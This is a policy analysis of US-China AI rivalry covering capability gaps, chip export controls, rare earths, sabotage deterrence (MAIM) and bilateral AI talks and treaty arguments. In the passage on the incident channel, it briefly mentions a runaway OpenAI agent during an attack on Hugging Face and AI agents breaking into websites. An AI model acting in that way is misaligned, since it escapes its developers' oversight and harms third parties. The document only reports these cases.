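Epoch AI, an American research organisation, combines many tests into a single index of what models can do. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government's estimate is similar. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, and put it about eight months behind. CAISI assumed that a model with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and found the abilities that best fit all the results. DeepSeek's own choice of tests suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing any results, and two of them were not public, so developers had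 little chance to train on those two.

Some commentators express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports Bloomberg Intelligence's June 2026 figure of 6%. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) had given 2.7% in April, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. These figures can be accurate and still mislead, because the best models now get nearly everything right on the easier tests. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics. But on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%.

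The gap narrowed in the first half of 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that Chinese model with an American one released six months earlier, and in cyber ability with one only four months older.

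After the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute prematurely declared that China had caught up (reported in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well below the newest American models at hacking tasks. The model ranked third in the world on one general index in July and ninth by mid-September (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that China's lag could reach nine months. A fair summary is that China trails by half a year, give or take a few months, though a single release can make either country's position look better than it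 is.

Part of China's progress may also depend on American models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this aggressively, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on it. If so, American companies could widen their lead by guarding their models more closely. But the committee was arguing for tougher policy, and nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they would lose.

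The United States' seven-month lead over China in AI models is hard to bargain with. The SALT I talks lasted two and a half years, and in talks that long, China would have time to match any model the United States had offered to hold back. Customers who lose access to American models can also switch to others. In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's most capable models to American citizens, and *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day later, at as little as a quarter of the price of comparable American models. Washington can offer or threaten more with the chips that keep its companies ahead.

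### Chip controls since 2022

The controls began on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Its Bureau of Industry and Security said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy and manufacture advanced chips. Since then, American officials have mostly closed gaps that companies found in earlier rules.

The first rule exempted powerful chips if their connections to other chips were slow enough, so Nvidia designed versions with slower connections for Chinese customers. In October 2023 the bureau dropped that test and measured processing power per unit of chip area instead. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the bureau also required licences for exports to more than 40 countries through which chips might reach China, and brought its equipment rules closer to those of Japan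 and the Netherlands. American leverage over chipmaking depends on allies because their companies make some of the machines China most needs.

In December 2024 the bureau extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need, and to more chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). A month later the departing Biden administration went much further with its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule divided the world into close allies with almost free access to chips, countries such as China with no access, and a middle group with national quotas, which Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares to Allied rationing in the First World War. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

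Trump then loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

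Chinese companies could meanwhile rent better chips abroad. The 2023 rule stopped them from buying advanced chips through a third country but did not clearly stop them from using chips somebody else owned there. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was already a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

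The Commerce Department restricted the renting of computing power to Chinese-owned companies on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence to provide such a company with more than a set amount of computing power from chips under US export controls. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can cover chips installed years ago. Importing advanced chips into five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, also requires a licence. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

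The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that the limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s. 750 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10^22 operations a day on the assumptions used earlier for the draft treaty. The table applies that rate to Epoch's estimates of the compute behind four models from 2025. Epoch is confident of the first estimate and calls the others speculative.

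| Model | Operations used in training | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | 4 × 10^24 | 2 months |
| Qwen3-Max (China) | 1.5 × 10^25 | 8 months |
| GPT-5 (United States) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 years |
| Grok 4 (United States) | 5 × 10^26 | 21 years |

A Chinese company renting just under the limit could therefore repeat DeepSeek's work of early 2025 but could not come close to the largest American training runs. Even that might not be allowed, since according to Jones Day the rule also requires a licence when remote access is used to train or supply models for Chinese companies.

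The rule has two weaknesses. First, its history may invite a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the government had earlier advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and that the bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over such rentals. Second, the administration is split. The bureau revealed this when it made the unusual announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the rule. Beijing has watched Washington tighten, abandon, loosen and again tighten its export controls in less than two years, and could reasonably wait for the next change.

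### What the controls have achieved

Epoch's figures suggest that a shortage of chips constrains Chinese developers. Most of the Chinese models of 2025 for which Epoch estimates compute used between 3 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of its estimate for GPT-5. American developers also had more money, so export controls explain only part of the gap.

It is much harder to show that the controls widened the gap in what the models can do. Epoch's comparison starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it can't show whether the gap was smaller before. If Chinese companies stayed within seven months of the frontier on a tenth of the compute, they either used chips very efficiently or learned a great deal from American models, and export controls couldn't stop either.

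Bessent said there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 because China was trying to build its own chips, and that China was probably many years behind. But the low orders have several possible explanations. Chinese companies may find domestic chips good enough, Beijing may want them to buy from Huawei even if its chips are worse, or the companies may have preferred to rent better chips than the H200 in Malaysia. The deadline for existing providers falls in mid-February 2027. If H200 orders rise after that, renting was probably a large part of the reason they had been low.

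China has made some progress with its own chips. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* says that Z.ai, which is under American sanctions, achieved that model's results on domestic hardware. One good model does not show that China can make enough chips for a whole industry. Washington has also tried to slow China's shift to domestic chips. In May 2025 it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

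Smuggling also weakens the controls, though outsiders cannot measure well by how much. American officials cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in the five countries that now need licences, and they have been investigating a Singapore-based company over suspected smuggling. According to lawyers in National Law Review, some chips probably did go on to China illegally, but there was little reason to smuggle them when renting seemed to be lawful. By that reasoning, the new rule increases demand for smuggled chips.

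### What China can withhold

China's strongest source of leverage is its control of rare earths, a group of metals with many uses, including in magnets for electric motors and missiles. China refines most of the world's supply. In October 2025 it announced export controls on them that also covered some foreign goods made with Chinese material. In China Daily's *China defends rare earth export controls, urges US to manage differences*, the commerce ministry said that these were "not export bans" and complained that Washington had introduced a series of restrictions in just 20 days. Trump threatened a 100% tariff and controls on critical software.

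Within weeks, China had used its October mineral controls to win relief from an American technology control. China suspended its controls for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule that had extended its export blacklist to companies majority-owned by those already on it.

Rare earths lose value as leverage when other countries open their own mines and refineries, just as chips do when China builds its own factories. On 17 November 2026 Trump met the leaders of India, Australia and Japan and promoted deals to reduce their dependence on any single supplier of critical minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. China has also restricted gallium and germanium, metals used in semiconductors. In August 2026 it tightened controls on drone parts and suspended factory inspections by some American certification bodies, according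 to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). American firms lost business in China because of the suspension, a kind of pressure Beijing can apply because its market is large. But threatening to close that market to American AI chips would have little effect if Beijing is already discouraging companies from buying them.

Open-weight models also give China customers and influence abroad that American chip controls cannot easily take away. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* gives the example of Cursor, an American coding company that built its own model on top of a Chinese one. The House committee believes that Beijing promotes open-weight models deliberately to make other countries dependent, and compares them to the cheap Huawei telephone equipment that later cost American taxpayers billions of dollars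 to remove. But the models give China less bargaining power than that comparison suggests, because a company that has downloaded one can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, and China could withhold only future versions.

China also generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, which lets it run less efficient chips in larger numbers, but it cannot put pressure on other countries by withholding that electricity. In the earlier worked example, cheap power lowers B, the value to China of signing an agreement, because it makes having no agreement less harmful to China.

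### Pressure or containment

McGuire and others who favour tight controls think that restricting chips would sway Beijing, while appeals to shared danger would not. The usual precedent is NATO's missiles in the 1980s. China's reaction to the November rule gives this argument some support. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day and asked Washington to return to "consultation and cooperation". Beijing would have had less reason to do this if it were indifferent to American chips. Xi still received Trump two days later.

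Opponents answer that Beijing cannot separate a safety proposal from a campaign to hold China back when both come from the same government. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023) considers it unlikely that Washington can persuade China to help stop the spread of dangerous AI while enforcing a policy aimed at China itself. The article distinguishes containing a rival from containing a technology, and argues that containing the technology requires China's help.

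The Chinese government talks this way. A foreign ministry spokesman called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, and a Chinese scholar in the same article described American policy as technological containment. Such statements are partly for show, since Beijing would complain about the controls whatever it thought of AI safety. But the suspicion is well founded, since a freeze on AI chips would keep China in second place.

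Each side of this dispute is probably right about a different period. Export controls hurt China most before it has replacements for the restricted products, but they also give Chinese companies a reason to develop those replacements. If American leverage declines over time, Washington has to use it early.

### The offer Washington has not made

Washington appears never to have publicly offered to relax its chip controls in return for limits on AI, though it has traded them for other things. In July 2025, when it again allowed Nvidia to sell the H20, a weaker chip, in China, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal on rare-earth magnets. That autumn, Washington suspended the blacklist rule in exchange for more minerals and a truce. It also allowed H200 sales in return for a share of the revenue.

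These trades undermine the claim that the controls are too important to national security to negotiate over. They also mean that the controls have so far done nothing to secure an AI agreement, since Beijing has no reason to think that limiting its models would get the controls lifted. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that competition had "nothing to do" with the understanding that humans should be involved in major military operations. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chip controls among the disputes the leaders did not resolve.

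The United States has good reasons to be careful about such an offer. If it sold China a million H200s in return for a cap on training and China later broke the cap, China would still have the chips. American officials also have to persuade Congress, where members of both parties accuse the Commerce Department of being too lax.

Rented computing power avoids the first problem, because the owner can switch it off. Washington could license a data centre in Singapore to serve a Chinese company on condition that inspectors monitored what the company trained there, and withdraw the licence if it broke the rules. The November rule created the licensing system this would need, although nobody in the administration has presented the rule that way. The offer would have to be generous enough to compete with China's own chips, and it would become less attractive every year as those chips improved.

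A second objection is that the controls were never meant as a bargaining chip. Their stated purpose is to slow China's military progress, and people who think a few months' lead could be decisive will not want to give it up for a promise. That position is coherent, but its supporters cannot also claim that the controls are a step toward a treaty.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a way for rivals to restrain each other without a treaty. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced an AI able to dominate them, and that knowing this should deter each side from trying to build one. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the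 nuclear age, and they think it already roughly describes the position of the United States and China.

The threatened state could escalate from spying on the project to secretly corrupting a training run or damaging equipment, then to openly attacking the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally to bombing it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear to one another so that a small attack does not lead to war. They also propose building large data centres far from cities and giving rivals enough information to see that ordinary AI services are not a bid for dominance. Besides deterrence, they recommend keeping AI chips and dangerous models from terrorists and rogue states, and building more chips at home.

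A country that is behind in AI still has bargaining power because it can block the leader's project. China could threaten an American project without matching American models, and the United States could not assume that a seven-month lead would let it finish first.

Whether the threat is believable depends on the threatened state's calculation. As a simple illustration, suppose that a rival's project has a probability q of producing dominance, that dominance would cost the threatened state D, and that sabotage would prevent it with probability s. If R is the expected cost of retaliation, sabotage is worthwhile only when

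s × q × D > R

With D at 100, s at 0.5 and R at 5, the threatened state should attack only once q exceeds 0.1, a one-in-ten chance. But nobody can measure q. Looking at the same data centre, the builder might estimate it at 0.02 and the threatened state at 0.3, so the builder could believe itself safe when an attack was days away.

Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger than deterrence in AI, since a missile launch is unmistakable. AI companies improve their models every few months, and no particular improvement clearly shows that a country is about to dominate the others. Intelligence agencies might see almost no sign of a breakthrough in algorithms.

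Sabotage is also much easier to recover from than a nuclear strike, because a developer can keep copies of a model in several places and restart a damaged training run from its last saved version. These copies and backups lower s in the inequality. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, delayed uranium enrichment without ending it. Bombing would do more lasting damage, but attacking a nuclear power's territory would raise R enormously. A state that expects its target to be better protected next year also has a reason to attack now, as some American generals wanted to do before the Soviet Union had the atomic bomb.

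Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can reply that these dangers exist whether or not anyone names them, and that governments do better to discuss them. This is their best argument, but it makes MAIM less of an alternative to arms control than it first appears. To avoid attacking by mistake, each government would need reliable information about what the other's largest data centres were doing, and getting that information is the main difficulty in verifying a treaty.

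## The US-China AI talks and the case for and against a binding agreement

Governments that might sabotage each other's data centres need a way to ask each other what is happening there. The United States and China have talked about AI on and off since 2024. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold a dialogue and set up an incident channel, but had not limited what AI either country may build. Their leaders had also endorsed human control over some military decisions.

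### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Two months later, the American national security adviser and China's most senior diplomat made tentative plans for the talks in Bangkok, according to The Diplomat's *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue Should Start With an Eye on Chem-Bio* (2024). The article recommended starting with AI that could help terrorists build chemical or biological weapons, since neither government wants them to succeed.

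Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. McGuire writes that the United States sent technical experts who outlined the dangers the two countries shared, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) is slightly more favorable to China. It lists the ministries responsible for science and industry, the economic planning commission and the internet regulator alongside the foreign ministry, but it doesn't show who spoke or how much they knew about AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that the foreign ministry led and the other agencies supported it. Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with climate talks, whereas Washington wanted to manage particular risks.

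Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the meeting's outcomes modest, but according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, the two sides did identify some critical areas of risk.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asialink, this simple joint statement took more than a year to negotiate, partly because talking to Washington about AI and nuclear security would put some distance between China and Russia. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that neither the Geneva talks nor the State Department post of one of their American leaders survived the change of administration.

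### The dialogue and the incident channel

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue between their governments. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May. Expectations were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a first meeting might settle basic terms such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

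Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The two lists nearly match on AI. Both include a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with another exchange in or by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* gives the American wording, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese.

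The two governments differ over what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, including today's systems. Chinese officials kept writing "AI". Their foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The name matters little, but it does matter that Washington announced an agreement Beijing would not confirm.

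Neither government said which incidents would justify using the channel or what one side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Triolo told VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. He said each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. They would also need technical staff to run the channel. Melanie Sisson of Brookings said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

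Reporting by companies may be the hardest part. A government cannot warn its rival about a runaway agent if the company responsible has not noticed it, and OpenAI did not notice its own during the attack on Hugging Face. A warning could also reveal what an American model can do and which security flaws it used, so officials may hesitate to send one. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if the two sides can protect such information.

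Political tension could also close the incident channel. Beijing has twice suspended other contacts over disputes about Taiwan. If it did the same with this channel, the two governments would lose it when a misunderstanding was most dangerous.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led the American side. On 10 November he said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later.

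The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions AI makes. He also said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", AsiaOne reported. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement.

The Chinese account is more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He does not mention the armed forces, and his call for cooperation does not show that Trump agreed. A day after the meeting, the United States had not published its own account, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

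The table shows how well documented each understanding is.

| Date | Understanding | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Joint statement |
| May 2026 | The governments will open a dialogue on AI | Chinese foreign ministry statement |
| September 2026 | Dialogue on risks and benefits, and an incident channel | Separate American and Chinese texts that largely match |
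| November 2026 | AI stays under human control | Chinese account of Xi's remarks |
| November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions | Bessent's television interview |

Bessent and Xi may well have been describing the same conversation, since a general principle of human control would cover military decisions too. But Bessent's own words could describe two different promises. Requiring humans to take part in "any" military decision would prevent a ship's defences from firing automatically at an incoming missile, while a rule covering only "major" actions probably would not. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained what counts as major, how much human participation is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance.

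Both armed forces have reasons to prefer a loose reading. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster so that it can act before its enemies do. He worries that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on whatever AI recommends. In September the American secretary of war announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026).

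Before the May summit, McGuire predicted that nuclear weapons would probably remain the only military field in which both countries would give up the advantages of AI. Shenzhen does not prove him wrong, because a commander can approve an AI's plan without giving up any use of AI. A domestic law might restrain American forces more. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and judgment in military AI, but Congress has not passed them.

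Trump and Xi are likely to meet again at the G20 summit in Doral, near Miami, on 14 and 15 December, according to an AP report of 4 December carried by Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*. They also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there, which will leave less time for AI.

### Talk but sign nothing

The R Street Institute wants the talks to continue without either government having to sign anything. It argues that a treaty restrains the country that honours it, and that if cheating is easy and hard to detect, the country that cheats gains an advantage. Its examples are Japan's exit from the naval treaty and the Soviet violation of the biological weapons ban. Talking carries much less risk. The Moscow–Washington hotline did not limit either country's weapons, but it let two enemies communicate in a crisis.

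On this view, the two governments should compare their worries about AI, set up crisis channels and look for common ground on military systems. R Street fears that officials who need something to announce at a summit will end up agreeing to binding limits. It especially objects to the Treasury being in charge, because a finance ministry has no expertise in AI safety and might accept a number that sounds impressive.

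So far Bessent has not made that mistake. The two governments have done roughly what R Street recommended, and Shenzhen shows a drawback of that advice. If China later gives an autonomous system control of a major operation, Washington will have no Chinese text to cite. An unwritten promise can also restrain the United States more than China, because American officials who described it on television will face questions about it from Congress and the press.

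R Street's argument depends on its claim that a research programme complying with an AI treaty would look the same as one violating it. That claim is reasonable for a few dozen chips in an ordinary building but much too strong for the largest data centres, which are hard to hide. The argument is therefore a strong objection to a low, permanent ceiling on training, but a much weaker one to a duty to declare large data centres. If China broke that duty, the United States would have given up little by complying with it.

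### Narrow talks with maximum pressure

McGuire agrees that both countries would suffer if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, and he thinks preventing this will eventually require cooperation. But he expects China to refuse any limit that would stop it from catching up with the United States, as long as it is close enough to believe it can.

He considers three courses. Washington could loosen its chip controls and hope that China keeps its promises once it has caught up. It could wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to change Chinese minds. Or it could close every loophole in the controls, which he thinks could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or even 24. He prefers to tighten the controls while holding talks limited to safety. He argues that China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on its own in return for limits on America's, and would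 keep its word because the United States would be strong enough to detect and punish cheating.

McGuire also says that the capability of AI models doubles every four months. This can only be a rough estimate, because capability has no agreed unit. At that rate, an eight-month lead is a factor of four (two doublings) and a 24-month lead is a factor of 64 (six doublings), which illustrates the gain he hopes for.

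A gap that large would give China a strong reason to negotiate and the United States a weak one. McGuire does not explain why the United States would limit its own models when it was so far ahead. In the SALT I talks, the United States would not trade away its lead in multiple-warhead missiles.

His account of verification is also hard to follow. He writes that any agreement signed today would be impossible to verify, yet he expects superior American models to make China fear detection later. Better AI might help analysts search satellite pictures and intercepted messages, but it would not get inspectors into a Chinese data centre or show them what its chips were doing.

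The recommendation to keep chip controls out of the talks is easier to defend. If Washington sold China better chips in exchange for a promise, it would shrink the lead that was supposed to make the promise reliable. But Beijing wants to discuss the controls more than anything else, and it may have little interest in talks that exclude them.

### A treaty as a way to cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose limits altogether. They argue that China strongly favors AI arms control because courts and regulators would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies could ignore it. They add that China is behind in leading models and the hardware to run them, so it gains whenever everyone else slows down.

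They add that AI gives inspectors nothing to count, and that the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email without any visible change. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software, cloud access and skilled workers for as long as possible, while America builds as fast as it can. They cite estimates that the West's hold on these inputs will have a half-life of five to ten years, and they think good policy could make it ten.

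The two reasons they give for China's supposed preference should be considered separately. A country that is behind benefits from a limit even if it complies. Under an equal limit on training, China could legally catch up with the United States and would then have to stop too. Americans who value the lead may reject that bargain, but China's wanting it doesn't show that it plans to cheat.

Dodge and Hochberg base their claim that China does plan to cheat on its conduct in trade and on earlier treaties broken by Germany and the Soviet Union. They also cite a hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used one of the company's AI tools to do 80–90% of the work of spying on about 30 targets. Roughly four of the break-ins succeeded. This is good evidence that China uses AI for espionage. But rivals have always spied on each other while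 negotiating, and no agreement forbade this attack.

Their evidence that China wants limits is thinner still. It consists mostly of the action plan that China's premier, Li Qiang, presented in July 2025 and his proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. They describe both as calling for international cooperation, shared technology and common governance. None of these is a cap on models, though they suggest that Beijing wants access to technology and a say in the rules.

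Dodge and Hochberg also use the same evidence for two purposes that don't fit together. They describe smuggled chips and Chinese companies renting banned ones through the cloud, and conclude that nobody could enforce a treaty. Yet their own policy requires the United States to track the same chips through the same countries, without Chinese help. If governments can follow chips well enough to keep them from China, they can probably follow them well enough to count many of them under a treaty. (A footnote discloses that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section of the article that covers verification.)

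Their argument about domestic law is better. An American company that secretly broke a treaty would risk lawsuits, leaks to journalists and hearings in Congress. A Chinese company acting with its government's approval would face none of these, so a treaty that each country enforced only at home would bind America more tightly than China. The usual remedy is outside inspection.

### What Chinese officials and experts ask for

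Chinese leaders talk about AI safety in general terms and tie it to equal treatment. In September Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, and should work together to prevent misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that "fairness" between the two countries included "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). McGuire's plan to widen the American lead would clearly be unfair by Wang's definition. After the November chip rule, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization told Global Times that Washington had to take concrete steps to undo the harm.

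The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that one country could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack by the other, and that small groups could gain biological capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, the center's deputy director, Xiao (2026), argues that the two countries can cooperate in practical ways while still competing. She finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official talks while AI incidents multiplied.

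These experts don't expect a grand bargain. The newsletter aisafetychina quotes one Chinese scholar who calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic. She suggests exchanges on how to test models, joint or parallel exercises, an agreed vocabulary and a way to communicate about incidents. Her proposals resemble R Street's, although R Street distrusts Beijing and she would presumably like fewer American restrictions.

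Chinese military writers are more suspicious of limits. McGuire reports that leading People's Liberation Army strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He quotes them to support his own case, but their view fits China's refusal to discuss the size of its nuclear arsenal.

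State media and state universities have to stay close to official policy, and much of what they publish in English is meant to persuade foreigners. Still, none of these officials and experts proposes a binding limit on the most capable models. If Beijing were eager for a treaty to slow America down, these publications would be an obvious place to call for one.

### Do the sceptics agree about China?

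McGuire says China will refuse limits, while Dodge and Hochberg say it seeks them. Both views can be partly right, because Beijing might welcome a rule that slowed the United States but reject one that slowed China. McGuire also thinks China would probably break any limit it accepted. They disagree mainly about what Beijing wants, and much less about whether to trust it.

If McGuire is right, Beijing would refuse an American offer of limits and making the offer would do little harm, but if Dodge and Hochberg are right, Beijing would accept, and the danger would begin with its acceptance.

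| What to watch | If China will refuse limits | If China wants limits in order to slow America |
|---|---|---|
| Its own requests | Chips and technology | Caps on training new models |
| Its answer to a cap that nobody can check | Delay or refusal | Quick acceptance |
| Its answer to an equal cap with inspections | Refusal of the cap | Acceptance of the cap, but objections to the inspections |

The public evidence so far favours McGuire. In Geneva the Chinese delegation complained about chips, and the 2026 texts contain no Chinese request for a cap. But Beijing may not have asked for one because it knows Trump would refuse, and officials may have said things in private that neither government has published.

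A government may object to inspection because it fears for its secrets, as the United States did during the INF talks, and not because it plans to cheat. A fairer test would use checks that reveal very little, such as counting chips at the largest data centres without looking at what they run. If China accepted an equal cap but refused even those checks, Dodge and Hochberg's suspicion would be much more plausible. If China accepted both, McGuire would be wrong that it is unwilling, and Dodge and Hochberg would have to explain how China planned to cheat.

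### The case for binding limits

Advocates of binding limits first point to the danger of going without them. If no great power will hold back alone, as Kissinger and Allison believe, any restraint has to be mutual. Voluntary promises are weakest when a company or government thinks it is about to gain a decisive lead, which is when restraint would matter most.

In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison propose working towards a treaty in stages. Talks would start with the American and Chinese leaders privately telling each other what risks they see and how they stop their own companies from exporting those risks. A group of scientists from both countries would advise them. Governments with advanced AI programmes would then negotiate an international framework and an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Kissinger and Allison also want rules at home to come first,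 including tests for extreme risks before a company releases a model.

This plan is more gradual than the essay's title suggests, and it fits poorly with the essay's warning that AI moves too fast for lengthy negotiation. Three years later, the two governments have held the private conversation but done little else, and they took more than a year to agree on one sentence about nuclear weapons.

Some people in the industry have since made a similar case. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. A company can do that by itself, but if it slows down alone, it may lose customers to a faster rival. Countries have the same problem, which is why slowing down seems to need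 an agreement that others will keep. Anthropic has a stake in the matter, since a limit on new models could also protect the companies that already have the best ones.

The supporters and opponents of a treaty differ over three quantities, and a simple calculation shows how they interact. Suppose that if both countries keep a limit, the United States gains R from the lower risk of disaster. If China cheats, the United States loses A by falling behind before it finds out. If c is the probability that China complies, signing is worthwhile when

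c × R > (1 − c) × A, or equivalently c > A/(A + R)

With R at 4 and A at 12, the United States should sign only if it is more than 75% sure that China will comply. If inspectors would catch cheating early enough to cut A to 4, that threshold falls to 50%. If the risk of disaster is so great that R is 36, the threshold is 25% even with A at 12.

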